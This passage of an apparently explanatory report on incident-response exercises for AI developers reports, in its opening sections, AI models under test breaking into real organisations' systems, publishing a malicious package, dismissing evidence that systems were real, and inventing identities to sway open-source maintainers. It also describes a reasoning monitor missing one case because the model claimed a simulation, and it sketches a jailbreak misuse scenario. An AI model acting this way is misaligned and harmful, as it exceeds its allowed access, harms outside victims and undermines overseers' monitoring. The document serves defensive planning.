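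### Anthropic's search through old test runs

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on Thursday, July 23. Anthropic found suspicious records that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. On Monday it told the three organisations and the contractor that had built the tests.

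Anthropic found the incidents within two days of starting to look, but the earliest dated from April. It later reported that each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given someone watching live plenty of time to intervene. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records.

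By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three victim organisations, and both had also missed the intrusion. One of the three lost credentials and had several hundred rows of production data exposed. In another case, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The registry's automatic security removed the package after about an hour. No other defence in Anthropic's account is known to have reacted at the time.

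The July review also missed a case. Anthropic had searched the runs that it believed could have had internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found more such runs, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a break-in. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. The narrower July search let Anthropic warn its first victims quickly, but it relied on an incomplete list of connected systems.

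Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide campaign that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company admits that the campaign overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An attack by an outside red team might have exposed the omission, but only if the rules of the exercise had included test systems. Planners tend to choose assets they already consider valuable, and a test environment full of fictional companies looks like a poor target.

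New monitors are part of the remedy. Anthropic now uses one that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, and it found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact to look for reckless behaviour, would have missed the case of the malicious package, because Claude had written that the systems around it were simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. This calls for some caution about OpenAI's calculation, since OpenAI also relies on monitors that read reasoning, although its monitors examine actions as well.

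Anthropic at first made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after further experiments suggested that Claude had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

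A developer can easily test how long a break-in would go unnoticed. The control team could place a fabricated record of a break-in among the day's genuine test runs, without telling the reviewers, and count the days until someone reports it. The longest delay among Anthropic's real cases was about seven months.

### Irregular and its clients

Irregular was the contractor in all four of Anthropic's cases. It employs several of the people who joined Gekker in calling for exercises on model theft. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the open connection.

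ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that Irregular also operated the environments involved in the incident Meta disclosed and in a separate incident involving OpenAI. The break-in at Hugging Face was not one of these, since OpenAI ran that test itself. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported a Google case in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

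Irregular eventually published what it called key findings from its own investigation. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, they added nothing to the earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. The firm had previously declined to say whether there were more incidents than its clients had announced. Security experts complained that it had left key questions unanswered. The complaint seems fair, because each developer can search only its own records, while Irregular can check whether the same fault affected several clients. Clients that have not yet found a problem need that information most.

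The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as four separate model failures. This explains how the models got online, but it explains less about what they did next, given Anthropic's later finding of recklessness. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's agents, which broke out of an environment OpenAI had built itself.

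Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is closed, to tell the model what is out of bounds, and to monitor runs as they happen. If a run goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the test. These rules give the tester more of the work, but the developer and tester still have to reach each other when something goes wrong. A joint exercise could test this, and one in 2025 would have taught Irregular and its clients a lot. The organisers could deliberately leave open a route to a harmless decoy server and see which company notices, whom it calls, and whether the developer can stop a test on the tester's machines.

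Some unwanted actions occurred without any boundary failing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests and counted 19 actions that nobody had authorized. ComplexDiscovery reports that in the most serious episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. Such misuse is harder for a response team to spot than an escape, because the connection itself is permitted.

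### What the incidents did not test

None of these accounts adds a confirmed theft of weights to the few earlier leaks. OpenAI's list of what its agents took includes credentials and source code but no model. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the company's first three cases. The Next Web also mentions a separate incident involving unauthorised users at Anthropic. If those users reached a running model but not its weights, the company could still cut off their access.

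The intruders here were also looking for small amounts of data. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes of test material, and the weights of a frontier model are more than a thousand times as large. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about how well alarms on large outbound transfers work. A developer could test those alarms by sending a dummy file as large as its model's weights out of its network on a weekend and checking who responds.

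## Writing the scenario: theft of weights, misuse and a breach

A planner does better to begin a scenario with the decision the exercise should test than with the attack. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff made the mistake of letting a hacking test keep running. A scenario built around that mistake would gain nothing from an ingenious break-in.

The decision has to be narrow enough that an observer can tell whether someone made it. "Respond to a theft of weights" is too broad. For the 3 a.m. alert, the decision is whether to disconnect a server before anyone is sure a theft is under way, even though hospitals use the server.

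The planner then picks an attacker who could plausibly force that decision on the company, and writes the hidden course of events, which is everything the attacker does and when, including the parts that staff may never notice. If an engineer checks a log that the planner forgot about, the control team can use it to work out what the log would contain, instead of inventing something that contradicts the next inject. The planner writes the schedule of injects last, noting for each one who receives it, what a competent response would be and what happens if nobody responds.

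*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a different order. It starts with a threat to national security, describes a plausible situation in which the threat arises, lists ways to detect it and then ways to respond, and ends with the gaps. In one of its three scenarios, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. This order suits the paper's purpose of finding out what the US government lacks. The paper also recommends regular drills to keep the government's plans up to date. A company that rehearses its own staff also needs a clock and a named decision, because slow escalation shows up only when somebody is waiting for an answer. But the paper's scenarios specify background facts that a company might forget to write down, such as what the model can do, how much pressure the developer is under and how much officials already know.

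### Choosing the attacker

An exercise with too weak an attacker makes the company look more secure than it is, but if the attacker can do anything, staff will blame every failure on that. RAND's study of model weights provides a scale for setting the attacker's strength, with five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so that a system at each level can probably stop attackers in the category with the same number. The table gives the upper limits of each category, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, and the main testing that RAND adds at the matching security level.

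| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Testing added at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Internal review at least once a year |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Elite outside red team with employee credentials and access to design and code |
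| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 | A year | $10 million | Red team with a record against foreign intelligence services; attempts to get weights out |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Active search for unknown flaws in critical software |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Limited outside testing starts at SL2, and SL3 adds a full red team. At SL4, the attempts to get weights out are partly automated. Software inside the protected network repeatedly tries to connect to the internet, and if it ever succeeds, the network is less isolated than the company believed.

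An OC3 attacker is probably the right opponent for most developers. Thiergart's personal impression in May 2025 was that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were well behind. They may have advanced since. An OC3 team of ten professionals with several months to prepare would strain a company moving from SL2 to SL3, but would not be certain to beat it. OC3 also includes insiders, who have much less money and skill but already have access.

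If the scenario involves an OC5 attacker, the planner can start the exercise after the weights have been stolen and test how the company responds. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, so staff who try to stop such an attacker will probably lose, and they will learn little from losing. The boundary between the top categories is rough. Some experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

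### The race against the copy

Responders can prevent a theft of weights only if they finish before the thief does:

**detection time + decision time + containment time < copying time**

Detection time runs from the first stolen byte until a person understands the alert. Decision time ends when someone with authority gives the order. Containment time ends when the data stops flowing, which may be well after the order. Copying time is the file size divided by the transfer speed. One terabyte is a million megabytes, so copying it takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, at 100 megabytes a second, and about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second.

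The full file size can overstate how long a thief would need to copy the weights. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller, because a thief may settle for a less precise copy or part of the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could cut the time for some thefts from months to days. A planner should therefore calculate the copying time for both the full file and the smaller effective size.

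| Speed | Amount the thief needs | Copying time | What the responders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB a second | 1 TB | 2.8 hours | Stop it, if someone on call may act without proof |
| 100 MB a second | 100 GB | 17 minutes | Very little; only an automatic cut-off is fast enough |
| 1 MB a second | 1 TB | 11.6 days | Investigate, consult and close all the intruder's routes together |
| 1 MB a second | 100 GB | 28 hours | Hold one or two meetings, then act |

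*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also divides thefts by speed. Some finish before people can intervene. Others last days or weeks, long enough for an incident response team to act. The slowest take months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the end.

A slow theft is harder to detect, however. One megabyte a second is about 86 gigabytes a day, and Rinberg and colleagues note that companies running models often send hundreds of gigabytes a day out of their data centres in ordinary service. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) covers some attacks in which detection depended on the speed of the leak. The planner therefore can't stretch the copying time to eleven days and still have the alert arrive within the hour. In the slow version, the opening inject might be a routine query about a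 bandwidth bill on the fourth day.

Limits on outgoing data, which the company sets long before any incident, give responders more time by slowing the copying. One arrangement RAND suggests for SL3 limits each approved researcher to one gigabyte a month. A dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte within that quota, or about eight years for the 100-gigabyte version. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's answers for hidden data, and calculate that this could lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

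### A theft on a Sunday night

Suppose the attacker is a criminal group in the OC3 category that has spent four months targeting the company and now controls the account of an infrastructure engineer who is on leave. At 2:10 a.m. on Sunday, the group starts copying a one-terabyte file at 100 megabytes a second. Unless someone interferes, it will have the whole file at 4:57. The monitoring tool takes 50 minutes to react to the volume. The company happens to have planned a move to a new data centre that weekend, which offers an innocent explanation for the transfer. Only the control team knows all this. The staff receive the following injects.

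| Time | Inject | Who receives it | Response expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Alert about a large transfer from a server that holds weights | Engineer on call | Opens an incident within 10 minutes and looks for an approved transfer |
| 3:15 | Calendar entry for the data-centre move, which does not name the server | The engineer, on checking the calendar | Calls the owner of the move, and wakes the incident commander without waiting for an answer |
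| 3:30 | The owner's voicemail | Whoever calls | Treats the transfer as unapproved |
| 3:40 | Call from a customer manager: two hospital groups use this server | Incident commander | Moves the hospitals to another server, or blocks only the outgoing transfer |
| 4:10 | Leave record of the engineer whose account started the transfer | Whoever investigates the account | Cancels the account's access everywhere; cuts off the server if it is still connected |
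| 4:57 | Notice that the copy is complete, unless the transfer has stopped | Everyone | Starts the plan for a confirmed theft |

The scenario deliberately withholds the proof until 4:10. A team that waits for it has 47 minutes left to decide and act. The call about the hospitals tests whether anyone thinks of a narrower measure than a full shutdown, and whether the company has ever prepared one.

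Suppose a team reads the alert at 3:10, gives the order at 3:50 and stops the transfer at 4:05. Detection took 60 minutes, the decision 40 and containment 15, so the team stopped the copy after 1 hour and 55 minutes, 52 minutes before it would have finished. The thief still has 690 gigabytes. RAND warns that with some common model designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The planner should decide beforehand how much the thief can take before the exercise counts as a failure.

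If the thief needs only 100 gigabytes, the same response fails. The thief has a useful copy by 2:27, half an hour before the alert, so practising phone calls won't help. The company would need an automatic cut-off or a stricter limit on outgoing data. This finding is awkward for an exercise meant to test people, but it is valuable, and the company can work it out on paper before the exercise begins.

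At 1 megabyte a second, the group would finish on a Thursday afternoon, eleven days after it began. If the alert comes on the first Wednesday, the team has about eight days left. Disconnecting the server at once is no longer so clearly right, because the intruder may have other ways into the network and could resume from another machine. Investigators have time to look for those routes and close them all together, and the police may want to watch for a while. But each day of watching lets another 86 gigabytes out, and a thief who needed only 100 gigabytes would have had them by early Monday. The slow version needs an inject that forces a deadline, such as a lawyer asking how much more the company is prepared to lose while it investigates.

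### When a copy may be gone

An exercise that ends when the transfer stops leaves out the decisions that staff are probably least prepared to make. RAND's study excluded how to limit harm after a theft, so planners cannot use it for this part of the scenario.

In the Sunday scenario, the next inject could come at 9 a.m. Investigators find that the stolen account also accessed another server holding weights on Thursday, and that the logs for that night are missing. Nobody can tell whether a full copy left the company. The team will be under pressure to settle on one version of events, if only because executives dislike uncertain briefings. A good team records separately what it has seen, what it infers and what evidence it lacks, and includes the uncertainty in its briefings.

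On Monday a ransom note arrives with a few megabytes of numbers attached, supposedly from the company's model weights. The exercise tests whether anyone knows how to compare this sample with the real weights without emailing those weights around. If the sample is genuine, the executives have to decide whether to pay. Unlike a victim of ordinary ransomware, who may receive a decryption key and can test it, the company would get only a promise to delete the file and could never check that the thief had kept no other copy.

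A planner might choose a scenario in which the stolen model is sold to a foreign buyer over one with a ransom demand. Someone at a conference tells one of the company's researchers that a firm abroad is about to acquire the model. The company has nobody to negotiate with and no clear deadline, and a government may be able to trace or prevent the sale where a private company can't.

In both versions, the authorities need to hear about the theft well before Monday. RAND's SL2 includes reporting even suspected severe breaches to law enforcement. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the US government keep at least one hotline staffed with people trained to recognise AI emergencies. The planner can test whether the company is ready to call by asking staff which number they would use and what they would say in the first minute. Officials will want to know what the model can do without its safeguards.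 The security team is unlikely to know, so somebody who has tested the model should be on the call.

### A safeguard that fails in use

The hard part of a misuse scenario is deciding how much of a working product to withdraw. For example, on a Tuesday afternoon a monitor flags a customer who appears to be using the model to hack into a water company. A reviewer reads the exchanges and finds that the customer has found a phrasing that stops the model from refusing requests. Colleagues try the phrasing on questions about pathogens, and it works on those too.

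In the hidden course of events, the customer is a security consultant whom the water company has hired to test its defences. The staff learn this from an inject after two hours. They might be relieved and close the incident, even though the phrasing that got past the safeguard still works for anyone else who finds it. The inject tests whether they notice that the safeguard failed even though the customer was innocent.

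The staff can choose among the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues describe, from blocking one user to shutting down or destroying the model.

Blocking the consultant's account takes minutes but doesn't stop other people who know the phrasing. An hourly request limit slows large-scale abuse, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer may need only a few requests. Filtering the model's output, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest for biological and chemical designs, may suit the pathogen problem, but engineers have to build and test the filter, and it will block some legitimate researchers. The company could forbid all security work, but users can lie about why they are asking. It could return to an earlier version of the model if the phrasing doesn't work on that version too. Withdrawing the model is sure to end misuse through the company's service, but it also cuts off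 every customer.

Two more injects make the choice harder. At 4 p.m. the phrasing appears on a public forum, so blocking individuals will no longer work. Soon afterwards an account manager points out that a large customer's contract promises notice before any interruption. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve the right to make such corrections in their contracts, set thresholds for action, name the people who decide, and arrange fallback systems for customers who cannot do without the service. The exercise will reveal whether a company has made these preparations.

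They also list reasons why a company might hold back, including lost revenue, legal risk, damage to its reputation and competitors that keep selling, so the head of sales should attend. The planner need not insist on one right answer. Either a filter within a few hours or a temporary withdrawal might be acceptable. The clearest failure would be to have made no decision by evening.

### A breach through a supplier or an insider

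The 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, is a good model for the supplier scenario. According to RAND, the attackers entered through one of Okta's vendors and gained access to 366 companies.

Suppose a firm that evaluates models for the developer calls at 5 p.m. on a Friday to say that an intruder has been using one of the firm's accounts for two weeks. The firm does not know what the account could access, and the developer's own monitors have shown nothing. The developer can't easily cut the firm off, because the firm's tests have to finish before a model launch on Monday. An hour later, the firm's lawyers tell its engineers to stop sharing logs. Then one of the developer's engineers discovers that the intruder could have used the account to alter the fine-tuning data.

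At that point the staff have to consider whether the intruder changed the model as well as what the intruder took, and the launch is in doubt. They are expected to freeze the fine-tuning pipeline and go back to a version known to be safe, two of the measures Gekker and colleagues mention. A further inject, based on the experience of Irregular's clients in 2026, could be a call from a competitor that uses the same firm and has found something odd.

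An automatic alert is much less useful against an insider, whose access is legitimate. Under RAND's SL3, about 20 people could copy the weights, and a transfer by one of them looks like normal work even though several people have to approve it. A colleague raising a concern is a better opening inject. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest.

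The planner can base a character on recent cases. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs under stolen identities.

The exercise should test whether the company will suspend a person's access on suspicion, and who may know about it. The normal response plan can hinder this, since the suspect may receive the incident alerts or be the incident commander's best engineer. At SL4, RAND wants employees to have clear instructions for reporting a suspicion outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. Lawyers and personnel staff should take part in this exercise. The suspect should be an invented employee, because a rumour about a real one could outlast the exercise.

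Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. Since the break-ins by models under test in 2026, a planner can make the suspect an AI agent with access to training code. Employment law doesn't prevent staff from suspending the agent, but they have to find every place where it runs, as at OpenAI, and may need a different model to read the logs.

### Decisions that other companies do not face

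Security teams will know how to do much of what these scenarios demand, such as cancelling credentials and saving logs, but rating the severity is less familiar. Companies commonly rate an incident by how many customers it affects, how much personal data is missing and how long systems are down. The Sunday theft would rate as trivial on that scale, because every service works and no customer has lost anything. A developer could therefore assign the theft of its best model to a junior team in the first ten minutes. The rating for stolen weights should depend on what someone else could do with the model, which requires advice from the people who evaluate it.

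Recovery is different too, because backups can restore files that a criminal has locked or erased, but they don't help when the criminal keeps a copy. In the misuse scenario, response teams may have to shut down a service that is running perfectly, whereas they normally work to get one running again.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked response frameworks and playbooks for AI incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Such a playbook could start as a list of the decisions in these scenarios and the person responsible for each.

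### Rehearsing the last incident

A written scenario includes only what its author has thought of, and authors tend to think of the last incident. After 2026, planners will be inclined to write about AI agents that escape from hacking tests. A company could become very good at catching those agents and still be unable to stop a bribed technician.

Scenarios drawn from publicly known incidents will over-represent attackers who were caught. RAND points out that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

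Starting from the decision is a partial remedy, because unforeseen causes can lead to the same decision. Practising disconnecting a server on weak evidence is useful to staff whether the culprit turns out to be a criminal, a colleague or a model. To choose the attack, the planner can consult RAND's list of 38 methods in nine categories instead of relying on memory, and pick a category that the company has never rehearsed. RAND considers eight of the 38 probably out of reach for attackers below OC4, and thinks many companies may have overlooked them.

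The control team could also prepare two copying speeds and three culprits, and draw one of the six combinations on the day, so that remembering last year's answers is less useful. The expected responses should then describe results, such as "the transfer has stopped", and leave the method open so that a team doesn't fail for finding a better one.

Other companies' near misses would also provide material for scenarios. Gekker and colleagues observe that a failure one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it recurs, and they propose shared collections of real incidents that companies could use to check their playbooks. A live attack by a red team depends much less on a script, but it costs far more than a tabletop exercise and still won't match a real event exactly. Wasil and colleagues accept that reality will always differ from a scenario, and aim for plausible ones.

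Rehearsing the last incident can also be useful, because the same problem can return quickly. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet three days after the company removed their first route to it. A company that repeats the Sunday theft scenario every year can see whether its 115 minutes have come down. It could also ask an outsider to write a new scenario each time.

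## Simulated attacks by outside teams in banking and nuclear security

In banking, outsiders both write the scenario and carry out the attack. Large banks in Britain and the European Union hire specialists to break into their live systems, and keep the plan secret from the staff who defend those systems. American nuclear plants have to fend off a mock assault team that tries to reach the equipment protecting the reactor. Regulators in both industries can require these attacks and follow up on the faults they expose. Frontier AI developers have no such regulator, but they could use most of the same methods.

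The British scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014, and the Bank of England runs it with the country's other financial regulators. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and revised it in January 2025. Adoption is voluntary, but since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the most important financial companies to undergo such tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) added detailed rules in June, copying the structure of TIBER-EU. DORA's term for the exercise is "threat-led penetration test", because the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the company being tested.

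### Preparing a bank test in secret

A test usually begins with a letter from the regulator. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a bank can also ask for a test itself, and the regulators may request one after an incident to check the fixes. DORA's rules cover banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, the largest stock exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. An authority can exempt a company if its size or risk doesn't justify a test.

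The bank then forms a control team, which CBEST calls a control group. The team has to be small, and some of its members must be at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents. One of them will then hear about it if an engineer is about to call the police or shut down a payment system, and can step in. CBEST usually allows one expert for each system under test, and the coordinator needs the regulator's approval to add anyone. Everybody involved refers to the test by a code name to keep it secret, because the European Commission expects security staff who know about a test in advance to be unusually alert.

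Next the bank and the regulator settle the scope of the test. DORA's rules require the bank to list all its critical functions and give a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. The bank's management body has to approve the list, and the bank has six months from the regulator's letter to finish it.

An outside firm then gathers threat intelligence by studying the bank as an attacker would, looking for staff names, leaked passwords, exposed software and revealing posts by employees. Under CBEST this phase takes about ten weeks, and the firm avoids direct contact with the bank's systems so as not to set off alerts. If it finds a serious security hole, the bank may close it at once. The testers can later act as though the hole were still open, so that the test still covers what an attacker could have reached through it.

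The firm turns its findings into scenarios. A DORA test uses at least three, and the intelligence report must include separate attacks on service availability, data integrity and confidentiality. One scenario may go beyond current intelligence and describe a threat the bank expects in the future. AI developers would need that freedom more than banks do, because they have few past thefts to base scenarios on.

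### Twelve weeks on live systems

DORA's rules require the attack itself to last at least 12 weeks. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about 14 weeks for the whole testing phase, including planning and review, and 9 to 12 months for an average project. In both schemes the testers work on the bank's real systems and try to reach agreed objectives, called flags. One flag might be control of an account that can release payments. The testers might use a deceptive email to steal an employee's password, then move from one machine to the next until they reach the payment system. The testers report to the control team about once a week.

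Unlike criminals, who can spend months preparing and can break the law, testers are bound by a deadline and a contract. If they get stuck, the control team can therefore give them a "leg-up", such as a working password or access to an internal network. This lets the bank test its inner defences even if the outer ones hold. The final report must list every leg-up, because reaching a flag with a supplied password does not show that an attacker could have reached it without that help.

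If the defenders notice the attack before it ends, the control team tries to contain the alarm and continue the test without revealing it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) tells the control team to plan how it will stop staff from alerting the police or outside response teams, whom they would have to alert in a real attack. This keeps the test from causing trouble outside the organization, but the test then can't show how good their report to the authorities would have been. As a last resort, the regulator may let attackers and defenders continue together openly, which the industry calls purple teaming.

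Testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupt a critical service or stray into systems outside the test's scope. The ECB also prohibits blackmail, threats and bribery. CBEST excludes physical attacks and attempts to flood a service with traffic. If a scenario ends in destruction, the testers may proceed only until they are in a position to do the damage. The control team can halt the test at any time.

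The two schemes differ in their timetables and in who may act as the attacker.

| | CBEST | DORA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Set by the regulators for each company | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, with planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers | Outside firms accredited for CBEST | Outside firms at least every third test, and always for the large banks the ECB supervises |
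| Testers' report | Draft generally within two weeks | Within four weeks |
| Joint review | Workshop with the regulator | Replay of the attack within ten weeks |
| Repairs | Regulator tracks them, often for 6 to 12 months or longer | Plan due within eight weeks of the authority accepting the reports |
| Final document | Agreed repair plan | Repair plan and attestation |

DORA's rules require an outside testing team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each, and to supply five references. The firm that gathers intelligence must always come from outside the company. Companies that use their own staff as attackers must have employed them for the past 12 months, and a team that combines staff and outsiders counts as internal. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) requires the large banks under the ECB's supervision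 to hire outside testers for every test.

Because the bank pays the outside testers, there is still a temptation to arrange a good result. CBEST deals with this by having each side report on the other. The testers are supposed to tell the regulator if the bank warns its security staff, keeps a vulnerable system out of scope or presses for a more favourable report. If the testers manipulate the process, the bank reports them to CREST, the professional body that accredits them.

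### Replay, repairs and attestation

Once the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders about it. Under DORA's rules, the defenders receive the testers' report and write their own, which lists each step they detected and the log entries that prove it. Both sides then go through the whole attack together. For example, the testers might say they copied a customer file at 2:10 on a Thursday, and the defenders might find that an alert appeared four minutes later but somebody closed it as a false alarm. Neither report alone would have explained why the copy succeeded. Afterwards, the two sides can try attacks that the testers had no time for.

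In CBEST, the testers also rate how well the bank detects and responds to attacks, and the bank can't vet this rating before the regulator sees it. They estimate how much further they could have gone with more time and money. This estimate is partly guesswork, but the bank needs it because a real attacker may have more of both.

The bank then draws up a repair plan. For each fault, DORA's rules require the plan to give the root cause, a remedy with an expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. Finally, the authority issues an attestation. It must record the test's dates and length in days, the functions covered, whether the bank used internal testers, and which documents the authority examined, but it need not record whether the attackers succeeded.

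The attestation shows only that a bank held a proper test, so a bank can do badly and still receive it. CBEST and TIBER-EU are deliberately not pass-or-fail tests. The European Commission urges authorities not to let officials who manage a bank's test supervise that bank while the test runs, partly so that the bank can treat the test as a chance to learn. However, the ECB says that a bank can lose its attestation over a breach of secrecy, and that the ECB can end a badly run test and order another.

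### What the latest British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. This figure is hard to interpret, because the summary doesn't count the tactics that failed or say how often defenders noticed. The weaknesses themselves are more informative. Testers took advantage of:

- systems that staff had not updated or had set up inconsistently;
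- weak passwords, and passwords that users kept in spreadsheets and open shared folders;
- accounts with more access than their owners needed;
- networks with too little separation, for example between the systems where engineers develop software and the ones that serve customers;
- monitoring that missed early signs of an attack, or missed data on its way out;
- help desks that did little or nothing to check who was calling.

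The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived employees, or a malicious insider. Banks had rated their own threat intelligence above target in every area, but a bank can know its likely attackers well and still fail to detect them. This suggests that self-assessment is a poor substitute for a simulated attack.

Similar faults turn up every year. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) and *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) both reported that their findings "again" showed the importance of basic security. The regulators test different companies in different years and publish the findings without names, so the summaries don't show whether a bank does better in its next test. They do show that simulated attackers modelled on foreign states and organised crime can get far by exploiting ordinary faults. An AI developer that still keeps passwords in shared documents could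 fix that before paying for a test.

The faults on this list that matter most for weight theft are the failure to detect outgoing data and the weak separation between development and production. Separation is probably harder to achieve at an AI company than at a bank, because the company's researchers need to work with models every day.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run force-on-force exercises in their present form since 2004, when they replaced an earlier programme that the industry had hoped to run itself. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to hold an exercise at each nuclear power plant at least every three years. Plants also run their own exercises every year so that each shift of guards gets practice.

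In an NRC exercise, inspectors first study the plant's defences and talk through possible attacks with its staff in a tabletop drill. A mock assault team then tries to enter the plant and simulate the destruction of equipment that keeps the reactor core or the spent fuel safe. The attackers and the plant's guards carry weapons that fire blanks and a laser beam, and sensors on their clothing register the hits. Explosives are simulated, so controllers follow the teams and decide whether a charge would have destroyed a door or a pump.

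The NRC sets the strength of the attackers in advance in its "design basis threat". The public version describes a well-trained and determined group that is willing to kill and die, carries automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their equipment secret. A plant has to be able to defeat this threat, but not a stronger one. For example, the NRC decided in 2007 to leave aircraft attacks out of the definition, so the exercises don't test defences against them. The definition does include cyberattacks, but the NRC inspects defences against those separately.

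After many exercises, the losers complain that no real enemy would be so strong. Defining the threat in advance prevents this argument. RAND's five categories of attacker could provide that definition for AI developers. If a developer announces that it defends its weights against a crime syndicate with ten professionals and a million dollars, the testers know what resources they may use, and the company can't dismiss a defeat as unrealistic.

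The attackers are mostly security officers from the nuclear industry who must meet the NRC's own training standards. They know how plants work and how guards think. But they also belong to the industry they are testing, and the 2005 law requires the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the outcome.

Plant operators learn the date of an exercise weeks ahead, mainly for safety. The guards taking part give up their live ammunition, so a second group has to protect the plant from real intruders. If a guard mistook an actor for a terrorist, or a terrorist for an actor, someone could die. The guards in the exercise don't know the route or timing of the assault, so they still have to work out what is happening and respond, but they arrive rested and expecting a fight. Although the exercise is a good test of whether they can defeat attackers, it is therefore a poor test of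 whether they would notice an intruder during a quiet shift.

The rule for failure is unusually clear. Each plant draws up "target sets", combinations of equipment whose joint loss would probably damage the core or the spent fuel, and the defence fails if the attackers destroy everything in one set. A set might contain the main cooling pumps and their backup. If the attackers destroy the pumps but never reach the backup, the plant has kept the reactor safe. The NRC can also declare a result indeterminate when something artificial, such as a controller's mistake, has spoiled the exercise.

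After a serious failure, the NRC expects the plant to add protection before the inspectors leave, for example by posting more guards until it has rebuilt a barrier. The finding then counts in the NRC's regular oversight of the plant, and the agency can punish the operator or, in an extreme case, suspend its licence. The NRC reports to Congress every year. The public version gives overall results but doesn't name the plants that did badly, because that would help a real attacker choose a target.

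These rules may become looser. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its reactor security requirements to reduce unnecessary burdens, and to issue final rules within 18 months. But the 2005 law sets the three-year interval, so the NRC can't lengthen it without Congress.

### Comparing the two systems

| | Bank tests | Nuclear force-on-force exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real systems and real intrusions, but testers may not do damage | Real plant and guards, but simulated weapons and explosions |
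| Surprise | Defenders do not know that a test is under way | Guards know the date but not the plan of attack |
| Danger | A crash, lost data or an interrupted service | Injury, or confusion with a real assault |
| Consequences | Supervised repairs; no pass or fail | Immediate extra protection; possible penalties |

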